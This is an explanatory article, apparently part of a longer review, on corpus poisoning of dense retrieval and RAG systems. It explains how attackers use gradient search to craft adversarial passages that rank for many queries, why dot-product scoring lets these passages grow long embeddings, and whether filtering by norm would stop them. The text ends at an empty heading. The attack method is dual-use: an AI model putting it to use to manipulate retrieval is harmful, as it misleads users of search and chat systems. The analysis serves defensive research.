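# Embedding norms in dot-product retrieval: why adversarial passages grow long vectors, and whether filtering by norm stops them

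## How dense retrieval ranks passages and how poisoned passages are made

Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each query and each text in a collection into a list of numbers, then compares those lists rather than the words. Older systems score a document by the query words it contains, so a search for "car repair" can miss a page about fixing automobiles, which a dense system will usually find. But anyone who can add a text to the collection can also compute a string of words whose numbers score well against many queries at once, whether or not the string makes sense to a human reader. In many systems, the lists of numbers these strings produce are abnormally long when treated as arrows in space, so a defender might try to filter the strings out by this length alone. How well this works depends on the scoring rule, the network and what the attacker knows about the defence.

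### Embeddings and the two ways of comparing them

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most of the encoders discussed here produce 768 numbers per text, whether the text is a four-word query or a full paragraph. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in 768-dimensional space, with a direction and a length. The length is called the norm, written ‖p‖ for a passage p, and it equals the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list.

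Developers train an encoder on queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, adjusting it until the relevant ones score higher. This training doesn't specify what an embedding's length should mean. According to Google's teaching material on similarity measures, items that appear very often in training, such as popular videos, tend to have long embeddings.

There are two common scores. The dot product of a query q and a passage p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms, which leaves only the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows. The two are related by

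q · p = ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ

They disagree, for example, when the query is at (4, 3) and the two passages are A at (3, 4) and B at (5, 12).

| | Embedding | Norm | Dot product with the query | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (4, 3) | 5 | | |
| Passage A | (3, 4) | 5 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Passage B | (5, 12) | 13 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 56 / 65 ≈ 0.86 |

Passage A's embedding is about 16 degrees from the query's, and B's is about 30 degrees away, so cosine similarity ranks A first. The dot product ranks B first by a wide margin because B's embedding is 2.6 times as long as A's, which more than offsets its larger angle.

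The query's norm doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every passage's score by the same factor. For a fixed query, the dot product therefore ranks passages by ‖p‖ cos θ and cosine ranks them by cos θ, which Feng and Watanabe (2026) state as a proposition in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*. The two rankings are the same if all passage embeddings have length one. Feng and Watanabe attribute a system's choice of score largely to inherited convention. DPR, an influential early dense retriever, uses the dot product, while the more recent BGE family uses cosine.

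### From scores to results

A search system embeds its passages in advance and stores the embeddings. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, scores it against the stored passages and returns the k passages with the highest scores, in what is called top-k retrieval. On a web search page, k is about ten, the number of results most people look at. Very large systems search approximately to save time.

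Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses the same ranking method to give a language model the top k passages along with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. k may be as small as three, and the user may never see the passages. A bad passage that reaches the top three can therefore have more influence than it would on a results page, where a person could see it and skip it.

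### Corpus poisoning

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, described the form of the attack that later work adopted. The attacker adds a handful of passages to the corpus, the collection being searched, so that they appear among the top results for queries the attacker has never seen. Corpus poisoning leaves the encoder unchanged, unlike the better-known poisoning of training data, which corrupts the model itself.

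An attacker needs no special privilege to add passages to a corpus that draws on open sources. Zhong and colleagues consider Wikipedia and Reddit. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, add public software documentation, customer-service records and web pages that the attacker owns. They assume the attacker cannot alter the encoder or read the corpus, which may change daily.

The attacker has white-box access, meaning a copy of the encoder with all its weights. This is a strong assumption for a proprietary service, but it is often realistic elsewhere because many products use encoders that anyone can download. MiniLM, a small open encoder, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by early 2025.

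The attacker also needs some idea of what people will ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish an attacker who knows the exact query, one who knows only its subject and has a sample of queries about it, and one who wants to reach queries of every kind. They regard the second case as the realistic one, because someone spreading a falsehood about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that figure. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, made passages without using any queries, aiming them at the corpus's own contents. Against two versions of the Contriever encoder, these passages reached the top 20 for over 80% of test queries when they were added in a quantity equal to 0.01% of the corpus. The two corpora were small, about 8,700 and 57,600 passages, so 0.01% is roughly one passage in the first and six in the second.

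The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the top k results. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k. The test queries are ones the attacker did not use, except where the attacker is assumed to know the exact query. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing k and the number of passages added. Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues count the top 20, while Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly count the top 10, which is harder to reach.

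The measure also covers only the retrieved passages, not the answer a chatbot writes from them. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM for retrieval, and added ten adversarial passages disparaging Potter. Over 20 questions, an adversarial passage reached the top three 65% of the time, but the chatbot's answer turned negative only 35% of the time. MiniLM compares embeddings by cosine, which ignores their length, so long embeddings are only one way to get a passage into the top k.

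### The attacker's objective

Suppose the attacker holds n sample queries with embeddings q₁, …, qₙ and wants one passage p that scores well against all of them. The natural target is the average score, and it simplifies:

(q₁ · p + … + qₙ · p) / n = ((q₁ + … + qₙ) / n) · p = c · p

Here c is the query centroid, the average of the query embeddings. The step works because the dot product distributes over addition, as ordinary multiplication does. If the earlier example had a second query at (2, 5), passage B would score 56 against the first query and 10 + 60 = 70 against the second, an average of 63. The centroid of the two queries is (3, 4), and its dot product with B is also 15 + 48 = 63. The same identity holds for an encoder that uses cosine, once every embedding has length one.

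The attacker can therefore compute c once and search for a text whose embedding p has the largest possible dot product with it, without using the thousands of individual queries again. Nothing in the expression limits the length of p, which is why this search produces long embeddings.

The average score is a proxy for the attacker's real goal, which is for the passage to beat the k-th best genuine passage on as many queries as possible. Ben-Tov and Sharif start from that goal but replace it for practical reasons. An attacker who cannot read the corpus does not know what score the passage must beat, and a count of successes changes in jumps, so it cannot guide a search that improves the passage gradually. In principle, the average can mislead, because a passage that scores very high on half the queries and poorly on the rest can have the same average as one that narrowly succeeds on all of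 them. In their experiments, however, the share of unseen queries with the passage in the top ten mostly rose as the search raised the average score.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also asked how much having to use real text weakens an attack. They simulated an ideal attack by placing a vector, without any text, in the direction of the centroid, and compared its success with that of their real passages. The real passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success. Because a dot product depends on length as well as direction, for dot-product encoders they gave the ideal vector a norm at the 99th percentile of ordinary passages.

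An attacker who can insert several passages groups similar queries and aims one passage at the centroid of each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best grouping is NP-hard. No known method does it efficiently in general, so attackers use standard clustering instead.

The attacker must then choose the passage's words and can't adjust them by small amounts as one can a number. But the encoder first converts each word, or fragment of a word, into a vector, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the score with respect to that vector, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in it. The attacker uses the gradient to estimate which substitutions are likely to raise the score, tries the promising ones on the real encoder, keeps those that help, and repeats. The idea comes from HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers. Computing the gradient requires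 the encoder's weights, which is why white-box access matters so much.

The output is usually incoherent text that includes words related to the target topic. Zhong and colleagues, for example, found basketball terms scattered through a passage aimed at basketball questions. An attacker can also put a readable message at the start and optimise only the words after it, as Ben-Tov and Sharif do.

### Three studies, and what became of the 2023 results

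Most of the direct evidence on norms comes from three experiments that share much of their material. MS MARCO contains 8.8 million passages and real search queries, and Natural Questions pairs questions with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

| Study | Encoders | Main targets | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Five, all dot product | Queries of every kind from Natural Questions and MS MARCO | Top 20 |
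| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Seven, all dot product | The same, plus attacks without known queries on two smaller corpora | Top 20 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, published at the security conference CCS in 2025 | Nine: four dot product, five cosine | Eight concepts in MS MARCO queries, among them Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and golf | Top 10 |

The table leaves out side experiments. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, also attacked ColBERT, which represents a text by many vectors instead of one.

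In their main result, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test questions on Natural Questions when the encoder was Contriever, which its developers trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers. Other encoders were much harder to attack. Against DPR, a single passage had no effect, and 50 passages reached the top 20 for between 19% and 28% of questions, depending on the version of DPR. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for all five encoders.

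Li and colleagues reran the original code and got broadly similar numbers for four of the five encoders. The exception was Contriever-ms, the version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.5% with one passage on Natural Questions; the rerun gave 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspected a misprint and wrote to ask, but got no reply. A misprint in one cell would not explain the gaps in the rest of the row. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, for example, the original figure was 34.9% and the rerun, done once, gave 95.3%. Some difference in set-up seems likelier, though nobody has identified one. Whatever the cause, the 2023 paper made Contriever-ms look far safer than it is.

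Zhong and colleagues scored each candidate passage against the queries in a batch one by one. In their reproduction, Li and colleagues used the centroid of the batch instead, which cut the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes with little or no loss of success. They also confirmed a limit that the 2023 paper had reported briefly, that passages made against one encoder almost never rank high in another. Most of their transfer tests had a success rate of 0.0%.

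The 2023 method optimised the fragments that an encoder takes as input, but a real attacker submits text, which the encoder may split into different fragments. Ben-Tov and Sharif's method, GASLITE, accounts for this. In tests with one known query and one poisoned passage, the passage ranked first every time against all nine encoders. Under the same conditions, the 2023 method reached the top ten for only 49% of queries on Contriever and 35% on E5, a popular cosine encoder.

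In their realistic case, ten poisoned passages added to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO appeared in the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries about a concept, averaged over the eight concepts, on six of the nine encoders. Targeting queries of every kind was still hard, and on most encoders 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them. Contriever was again far more vulnerable than the others, and Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that the literature's heavy reliance on it had given a biased view of retrievers in general.

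Results on newer encoders partly support this. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested the faster version of the 2023 attack on Contriever and seven more recent encoders, six of them built on large language models. With 50 passages, the attack's success rate against Contriever was between 89% and 99.5%, depending on the dataset. Against the other seven it was below 25% in all but two cases, and against one of them, GTE, it was zero on every dataset. The paper attributes Contriever's weakness largely to its dot-product scoring, which lets an adversarial passage rank higher by having a longer vector. The low rates for the other encoders come from an older attack that targets queries of every kind. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to target a single concept on a small encoder from the Qwen3 family, the encoder was about as vulnerable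 as the average of their original nine.

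## Why the dot product rewards long embeddings

For a fixed query, the dot product ranks passages by ‖p‖ cos θ, so a passage's score can rise if its embedding turns towards the query, which raises cos θ, or if it grows longer. Under cosine similarity, only turning helps. Turning has a limit, because cos θ never exceeds one and a single embedding can't point at many different queries at once. The dot product doesn't limit length, but encoders do, some much more tightly than others.

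### Turning and lengthening compared

Feng and Watanabe derive how fast each score changes when only the passage's length or only its angle to the query changes.

| | Rate of change as the passage lengthens | Rate of change as the angle widens |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | ‖q‖ cos θ | −‖q‖ ‖p‖ sin θ |
| Cosine | 0 | −sin θ |

In the earlier example, the query at (4, 3) and passage A at (3, 4) both have length 5, and their cosine is 0.96. Lengthening A by one unit without turning it adds 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 to its score of 24. Turning A to point in the same direction as the query, without lengthening it, adds only 1, because two vectors of length 5 can't score more than 25.

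Turning an embedding toward the query without changing its length can multiply a positive score by at most 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. An embedding at 60 degrees to the query can at most double its score this way, and one with a cosine of 0.8 can gain at most 25%. Doubling the embedding's length doubles the score at any angle below 90 degrees. As an embedding becomes better aligned with the query, more of any further gain has to come from length.

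Rewarding long embeddings also helps in ordinary search. Feng and Watanabe trained a version of Contriever with a score that counted the length of each passage's embedding. Its ranking quality was 33.4 on a 100-point scale when they also counted length at search time, and 27.3 when they ignored it. The encoder had learned to give relevant passages longer embeddings on the whole, and an attacker exploits the same signal.

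### The gradient with respect to the passage

An attacker who targets many queries maximises c · p, where c is the query centroid. Written out, c · p is c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ and so on through all 768 numbers, so its derivative with respect to each number in p is the matching number in c. The gradient is therefore the centroid itself:

∇(c · p) = c

This gradient is the same wherever p lies, so it doesn't weaken as the passage's embedding gets longer. It has one part along p, which lengthens the embedding, and another at right angles to p, which turns it. If φ is the angle between c and p, the two parts have lengths ‖c‖ cos φ and ‖c‖ sin φ. With the centroid at (3, 4) and passage B at (5, 12), the part along B is 63/13 ≈ 4.85 and the part across it is 16/13 ≈ 1.23, so following the gradient mostly lengthens B.

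Under cosine, the attacker maximises c · p / ‖p‖ instead, with c now the average of unit-length queries. The gradient becomes

∇(c · p / ‖p‖) = (c − (c · p̂) p̂) / ‖p‖

where p̂ is p scaled to length one. The term (c · p̂) p̂ is exactly the part of c that lies along p, and subtracting it leaves only the part that turns the embedding. Putting the same c and B into the formula, for comparison, gives a gradient of about (0.087, −0.036). Its dot product with B is zero, so a small step in that direction earns nothing through length.

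*Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval* (2026) shows that for any score that depends only on cosines, the gradient with respect to a vector is at right angles to that vector. Multiplying the vector by a positive number α leaves all its cosines unchanged, so the score doesn't change and its derivative with respect to α is zero. At α = 1, that derivative is the dot product of the vector and its gradient, so the two are at right angles.

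Feng and Watanabe also checked this numerically. Using the loss that trains the encoder, they measured the average squared size of the gradient along Contriever's passage embeddings. It was about 10⁻³·⁵ under the dot product and 10⁻²⁰ under cosine, which is zero up to rounding error.

An embedding can still grow under cosine similarity, even though cosine doesn't reward length. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) points out that a step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, a step of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 12 produces a vector of length 13. The step improves the score only by changing the vector's direction, so shrinking the vector back to length 12 would not change the score.

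Without the reward for length, a passage can still score highly because of its direction. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, used cosine alone to optimise strings of mostly punctuation, each against a single query. On Contriever, these strings outscored the best relevant passage for 67% to 99% of queries, depending on the dataset.

In practice, an attacker can change p only by changing the passage's words. If a substitution changes the embedding from p to p + Δ, the score changes by exactly c · Δ. An attack that keeps substitutions with a positive c · Δ will keep them whether they lengthen the embedding or turn it. If the score is positive, a substitution that lengthens the embedding by 10% without turning it raises the score by 10%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about norms. Neither the 2023 attack nor GASLITE in its standard form has a term that rewards long embeddings,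 yet both produce them on some encoders.

### Why direction runs out

Zhong and colleagues explain the long embeddings with a short argument:

1. A query and a passage interact only through their inner product, so for a given query the score is proportional to the passage's norm times the cosine.
2. No passage can have an angle of zero to a wide set of queries.
3. The attacker should therefore concentrate on producing passages with large norms.

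They support the conclusion with ten adversarial passages made against Contriever, whose norms stand well apart from those of ordinary Wikipedia passages.

The first premise follows from the definition of the dot product. The second is true of any set of queries that point in different directions, but it doesn't determine how much cosine similarity the attacker loses. If the queries lie within a few degrees of one another, a passage in the middle gets nearly the maximum cosine with each.

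The loss can be calculated exactly. Suppose all the queries have length one, which doesn't affect any ranking. The average cosine between a passage and the queries is then c · p̂. Since p̂ has length one, this can't exceed ‖c‖, and it reaches ‖c‖ only when the passage points along the centroid. The length of the centroid is therefore a cap on the average cosine. Multiplying out c · c gives that length:

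‖c‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) s

Here n is the number of queries and s is the average cosine between two different queries. The 1/n comes from the n terms in which a query meets itself and scores 1. As the queries become more diverse, s falls and the cap falls with it. For 100 queries:

| Average cosine between two different queries | Highest possible average cosine for one passage | Norm needed for an average score of 1 |
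|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.03 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 |

The last column shows how length compensates under the dot product. A passage aimed at queries with an average cosine of 0.1 needs almost three times the norm of one aimed at queries with an average cosine of 0.9. Under cosine, length doesn't help, so the attacker has to add more passages or reach fewer queries.

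Adding passages helps because each one can serve a narrower group of queries, which has a longer centroid. Ben-Tov and Sharif scale the query embeddings to length one and group them with k-means, a standard clustering method. They show that k-means favours groups of similar queries. For unit-length queries, the k-means objective is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the squared centroid lengths, weighted by group size, which raises the cap that centroid length places on each passage.

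Real query embeddings in a dot-product system don't have length one, which makes the attack slightly less efficient. Longer query embeddings get more weight in the centroid, even though their length doesn't affect which passages rank first for those queries.

Zhong and colleagues' conclusion also requires an encoder that will produce a long embedding when given the right words, which their two premises don't establish. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results show how much this matters. The figures below are the share of unseen queries for which an adversarial passage reached the top ten.

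| Encoder | Score | One passage, queries about one concept | 100 passages, queries of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 99.2% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 5.7% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 9.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 0.9% |

On every encoder in the table, attacks succeed less often against queries of every kind than against queries about a single concept, even with 100 times as many passages. This is consistent with a cap that shrinks as queries become more diverse. But the two Contriever models are far more vulnerable than ANCE and mMPNet, which also use the dot product. For queries about one concept, E5 is more vulnerable than ANCE or mMPNet, even though it uses cosine. The scoring rule makes it possible to win by length, but how much an attacker can exploit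 this depends on the encoder.

### A passage that outscores the query itself

When an attacker targets only one query, the centroid is the query itself, so a passage can in principle reach a cosine similarity of 1. If embeddings grew only because cosine similarity was capped below 1, we would expect little growth here. Ben-Tov and Sharif give an example in which an embedding grew anyway. The query asks for the name of the fictional cowboy Hopalong Cassidy's horse, and they made a separate adversarial passage for each encoder.

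| Text scored against the query | Contriever-ms, dot product | E5, cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The query itself | 2.36 | 1.00 |
| The adversarial passage | 4.29 | 0.98 |
| The best genuine passage | 1.97 | 0.91 |

On E5, no passage can score higher than the query's own text, and the adversarial passage scores 0.07 higher than the best genuine one. On Contriever-ms, the adversarial passage scores 1.8 times as high as the query's own text.

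These scores give a minimum length for the passage's embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif write the encoder as one function for queries and passages. If the same network does embed both, the query's score against itself is the square of its embedding's norm, so that norm is √2.3556 ≈ 1.535. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product never exceeds the product of the two norms, so the adversarial passage's norm must be at least 4.2879 / 1.535 ≈ 2.79.

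The norm would be 2.79 only if the passage pointed in the same direction as the query. With a cosine of 0.8, it would be about 3.5. Both values are unusual for this encoder, where a norm of 2 is already among the largest for ordinary passages. The same calculation gives a minimum norm of 1.28 for the best genuine passage.

The adversarial passage's embedding didn't need to be this long to rank first. It would have beaten the best genuine passage with a norm of 2 and a cosine above about 0.64, or with the query's norm of 1.53 and a cosine above 0.84. The attack overshot because it maximizes the score, which keeps rising after the passage reaches first place. At least part of the extra length in this example is a by-product of that objective, and an attacker with a reason to avoid it could try to make the embedding shorter.

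The example is fairly typical of the encoder. Across 50 queries attacked one at a time, GASLITE's passages scored an average of 3.65 on Contriever-ms, while a cruder attack that pastes the query into the passage averaged 1.62.

### Whether a long enough embedding can reach every query

Ben-Tov and Sharif write that, in theory, the attacker's objective allows an embedding so long that the system would retrieve it for any query, but this is true only of queries whose cosine with the embedding is positive. Lengthening an embedding multiplies its score, so a negative score becomes more negative. Passage B at (5, 12) scores 25 − 36 = −11 against a query at (5, −3), and making B ten times as long changes the score to −110. If the query and the embedding are at 90 degrees, the score is zero at any length.

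For a query with a positive cosine, some finite length is always enough. If t is the score of the k-th best genuine passage, the adversarial passage enters the top k once

‖p‖ > t / (‖q‖ cos θ)

The required length can be very large, however. Suppose the query has length one and the score to beat is 0.9. An embedding with a cosine of 0.3 needs a norm above 3, one with a cosine of 0.1 needs a norm above 9, and one with a cosine of 0.01 needs a norm above 90. The formula allows such vectors, but the encoders in these studies may not produce them.

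There may be no single direction with a positive cosine to every query. One does exist for any set of up to 768 linearly independent query embeddings, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For larger sets, one exists unless some weighted average of the queries, with no negative weights, is zero. Even when such a direction exists, the centroid may not point in it. The queries' average score against their centroid c is ‖c‖², which is positive unless c is zero, but a few queries that differ from the rest can still have negative scores.

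If embeddings pointed in all directions equally, the claim that the dot product rewards long embeddings would fail for about half of all queries. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their cosine is typically about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in size and equally likely to be negative or positive. Many encoders don't spread their embeddings this evenly, so positive cosines are much more common.

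### Anisotropy

An encoder is anisotropic when its embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated texts have a clearly positive cosine. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) reports this pattern in dense retrievers built on BERT, the language model underneath Contriever, DPR and many others. It also cites studies that trace the pattern to outlier dimensions, a few positions in the vector that hold extreme values. A position that holds a large value of the same sign in every embedding adds a large positive amount to every dot product, whatever the texts are about.

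*MultiContrievers* (2024) measured the effect in a set of Contriever-type encoders with different random initializations. For most of them, the average cosine between 1,000 randomly chosen texts was between 0.28 and 0.32. All the texts were biographies, so some of that similarity may come from the shared genre, but the figure is about eight times the typical size of the cosine between random directions. In one encoder the cosines varied much more, from −0.03 to 0.53.

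Ben-Tov and Sharif's control condition provides a similar check without the shared genre. They scored toxic statements, chosen without regard to the query, against 50 search queries. On Contriever-ms the average score was 0.487 with a standard deviation of 0.099, so zero is almost five standard deviations below the average. Contriever's scores were similarly far from zero. On MiniLM the average was 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.062. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 40% are negative. Running MiniLM without normalising its embeddings would leave many queries vulnerable to long passages, but a passage aimed at one subject would have little or no effect on a large share of queries about other subjects.

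Ben-Tov and Sharif found that more anisotropic encoders tended to be easier to attack, including among those that use cosine. It isn't obvious why anisotropy would help an attacker under cosine, since the direction that all embeddings share also raises the scores of genuine passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that fewer adversarial passages can cover queries confined to a narrower region, but they report only a correlation and leave its cause to later work.

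Under the dot product, an adversarial passage with an unusually large component in the shared direction scores higher on nearly every query. Genuine passages also have a component in that direction, but theirs is of ordinary size.

A rough calculation shows that the required lengths are plausible. If queries were as similar to one another as the biographies in *MultiContrievers*, with an average cosine of about 0.30, a passage aimed at the centroid of a large set would have an average cosine of about 0.55 with them. For a query of norm 1.53, like the one about the horse, a cosine of 0.55 adds 0.84 to the score per unit of passage norm. The passage would therefore need a norm of about 2.3 to match a genuine passage that scores 1.97. GASLITE reached at least 2.79 in that example, but it was aiming at a single query, and the same norm may be harder to reach in another direction. The cosine also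 comes from different encoders and texts, so the calculation gives a rough idea of the norm needed but can't predict a success rate.

Positive cosines aren't universal among text encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 encoders and describes the fine-tuned ones commonly used for retrieval as having well-spread embeddings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Contriever, because Parupudi defines anisotropy by how unevenly embeddings vary across directions, while Ben-Tov and Sharif use the average cosine between random texts. Embeddings can vary evenly around a centre far from the origin, and most pairs then still have a positive cosine. The average cosine and how often the cosine falls below zero are therefore more relevant for judging how exposed a particular encoder is to long vectors.

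Even on the two Contriever models, attacks aimed at all kinds of queries miss some of them. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Ben-Tov and Sharif report the cosines for those queries, so it isn't clear how many the attacks would have reached with a longer embedding and how many they would have missed at any length.

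## How far different encoders let the norm grow

Attackers submit text, and the encoder determines the norm of its embedding. The norms attackers have achieved vary widely between encoders. On Contriever, adversarial passages have about five times the norm of ordinary ones, while on Dragon+, a newer dot-product encoder, their norm is only about 8% larger.

### Measured norms

Both figures come from Li and colleagues, who attacked ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments, without known queries and measured the resulting adversarial passages. They pooled the passages from all their runs, each of which added between one and about 43. The norms below appear to be averages.

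| Encoder | Ordinary passages | Adversarial passages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.04 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.08 |

Only the ratios are comparable between encoders, because multiplying every Contriever embedding by 40 would bring its norms close to Dragon+'s without changing any rankings.

The value of 1.69 is unlikely to be peculiar to ArguAna, because Contriever's ordinary norms look similar on other collections. After looking at the norms of Wikipedia passages, Zhong and colleagues chose maximum norms from 1.5 to 2.25 to test as a defence. On MS MARCO, 2 is among the largest ordinary norms for Contriever-ms.

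The adversarial norms are less certain, because they are the norms one search found, not necessarily the largest the encoder can produce. Li and colleagues' passages are 50 tokens (words or word fragments) long. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, there are about 10²²⁴ such passages. The search tried a tiny fraction of them, and it optimized for high scores, not length. When Li and colleagues ran the search against Contriever-ms for up to 20,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000, its success generally kept improving. They didn't report how the norms changed, but a longer or better search could well find longer embeddings on either encoder.

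### What the extra length buys

A longer embedding can match a genuine passage's score at a wider angle to the query. If the genuine passage has norm N and cosine g with the query, an adversarial passage of norm M ties with it at a cosine of g × N / M. The table applies this formula to the ArguAna norms.

| Cosine of the genuine passage | Cosine needed on Contriever | Cosine needed on Dragon+ |
|---|---|---|
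| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

A genuine passage whose cosine with the query is 0.8 is about 37 degrees from it. An adversarial passage can tie with that passage while being 81 degrees from the query on Contriever, but only 42 degrees on Dragon+.

This makes a large difference to an attacker who wants one passage to be retrieved for many queries. By the earlier formula for the highest possible average cosine, one passage can average 0.16 over 100 almost unrelated queries, whose average cosine with one another is only 0.015. It can average 0.74 only if the queries' average cosine with one another is at least 0.54. These are averages, so the passage would beat its competitors on some queries and lose on others.

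The required cosine on Contriever is also well below the average cosine between random biographies, which is about 0.3 on most of the encoders in *MultiContrievers*. If ArguAna's queries and adversarial passages are about as similar as those biographies, a norm of 8.51 is more than enough for a passage to beat a typical competitor without being specially aligned with the query.

The calculation assumes that the genuine passage has a typical norm. The best genuine passages may have larger norms, since encoders can learn to give relevant passages longer embeddings. This would matter little on Contriever, where the adversarial passage would still need a cosine of only 0.19 against a genuine passage with a norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.8. On Dragon+, a genuine passage with a norm 8% above average would cancel the attacker's whole advantage.

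### Separating length from direction in the scores

Ben-Tov and Sharif plotted the norms of ordinary and adversarial passages from their attacks on single concepts. They found that GASLITE succeeded more often on encoders where its passages had larger norms. They name Contriever as an encoder that allows large norms and mMPNet as one that limits them, but do not settle what causes the difference.

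Their attacks on single queries are another way to check for norm growth. The table gives the average score over 50 queries for four kinds of passage, each containing a toxic statement unrelated to the query.

| Encoder | Statement alone | With the query pasted in | 2023 attack | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 3.45 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.49 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 3.65 |
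| ANCE | 698.4 | 710.1 | 718.7 | 719.2 |
| mMPNet | 5.9 | 27.1 | 38.1 | 41.2 |

Comparing the first column with the last is a misleading way to judge how far an encoder lets the norm grow. GASLITE raises the score about sevenfold on both Contriever and mMPNet, even though Ben-Tov and Sharif single out mMPNet for limiting norms. Changing the vector's direction can raise the score this much on its own when the unrelated text starts with a very small cosine.

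The passage with the query pasted in is a better baseline, because it already points roughly towards the query. On the five cosine encoders, where length can't affect the score, GASLITE's passages score between 1.1 and 1.6 times as high as this baseline. The ratio on mMPNet is 1.5, so a change in direction alone could explain it. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a cosine encoder built on the same language model as mMPNet, and its ratio was 1.6. The ratios are 2.5 on Contriever and 2.3 on Contriever-ms, well above those on the cosine encoders. This suggests that much of the gain on the Contriever models comes from length.

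On ANCE, GASLITE scores only 1.3% higher than the pasted query and less than 0.1% higher than the 2023 attack. The two attacks search differently but reach nearly the same score, which suggests that both were close to a ceiling. On Contriever, GASLITE's score is 2.6 times that of the 2023 attack. Part of that gap comes not from norms but from the score the 2023 attack loses when its tokens are converted to text.

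GASLITE raised the score on ANCE by only 20.8 points, but that was almost seven times the standard deviation of scores for the unrelated statement (3.1), and its passage ranked first for each of the 50 queries. A limit on vector length does not stop an attack that can point the passage's vector in the right direction, at least when it targets one known query.

### Layer normalisation

ANCE's ceiling is probably due to layer normalisation, the last step that produces its embeddings, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. It subtracts the list's mean from each number and divides by the list's standard deviation. It then multiplies each position by a factor called a gain and adds a constant called a bias. Training sets the gains and biases, which stay the same for every text.

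Suppose the input is (2, 4, 6, 8). The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the first two steps, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, give about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The norm of this vector is exactly 2, the square root of the number of positions. Starting from (200, 400, 600, 800) gives the same result, because the standard deviation is also 100 times larger. With 768 positions, the norm after these two steps is always √768 ≈ 27.7, unless all the inputs are equal.

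Unequal gains give an attacker some control over the norm. If the last position in the example has a gain of 2 and the others have a gain of 1, the input (2, 4, 6, 8) gives a norm of 3.07. Changing the order to (2, 4, 8, 6) gives 2.14, because a smaller value is now in the position with the large gain. An attacker could therefore lengthen an embedding by finding text that puts large values where the gains are large. But without biases, the norm cannot exceed √768 times the largest gain, and biases can add at most the norm of the bias vector.

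ANCE's scores suggest that its gains are close to 1. With all gains at 1 and no biases, every query and passage would have a norm of 27.7, and no score could exceed 27.7² = 768. GASLITE's average score of 719.2 would then correspond to a cosine of 0.94, within the range of 0.83 to 0.97 it reached on the cosine encoders. The norms can't be much smaller than 27.7, because the product of the two norms must be at least as large as the score. If the gains were twice as large, the limit would be 3,072 and GASLITE's cosine would be only 0.23, which is implausibly low for a passage optimised to match the query.

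The same reasoning implies that ANCE's embeddings span a very narrow range of directions. At a norm of 27.7, even the unrelated statement would have a cosine of 0.91 with the query. This would explain why differences of a few points matter so much in its rankings.

Ben-Tov and Sharif list layer normalisation among ANCE's design features but don't test whether it limits the norm. Mathematically, it must impose some limit. How tight that limit is depends on ANCE's gains and biases, and the scores give only indirect evidence of these.

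### Averaging token vectors

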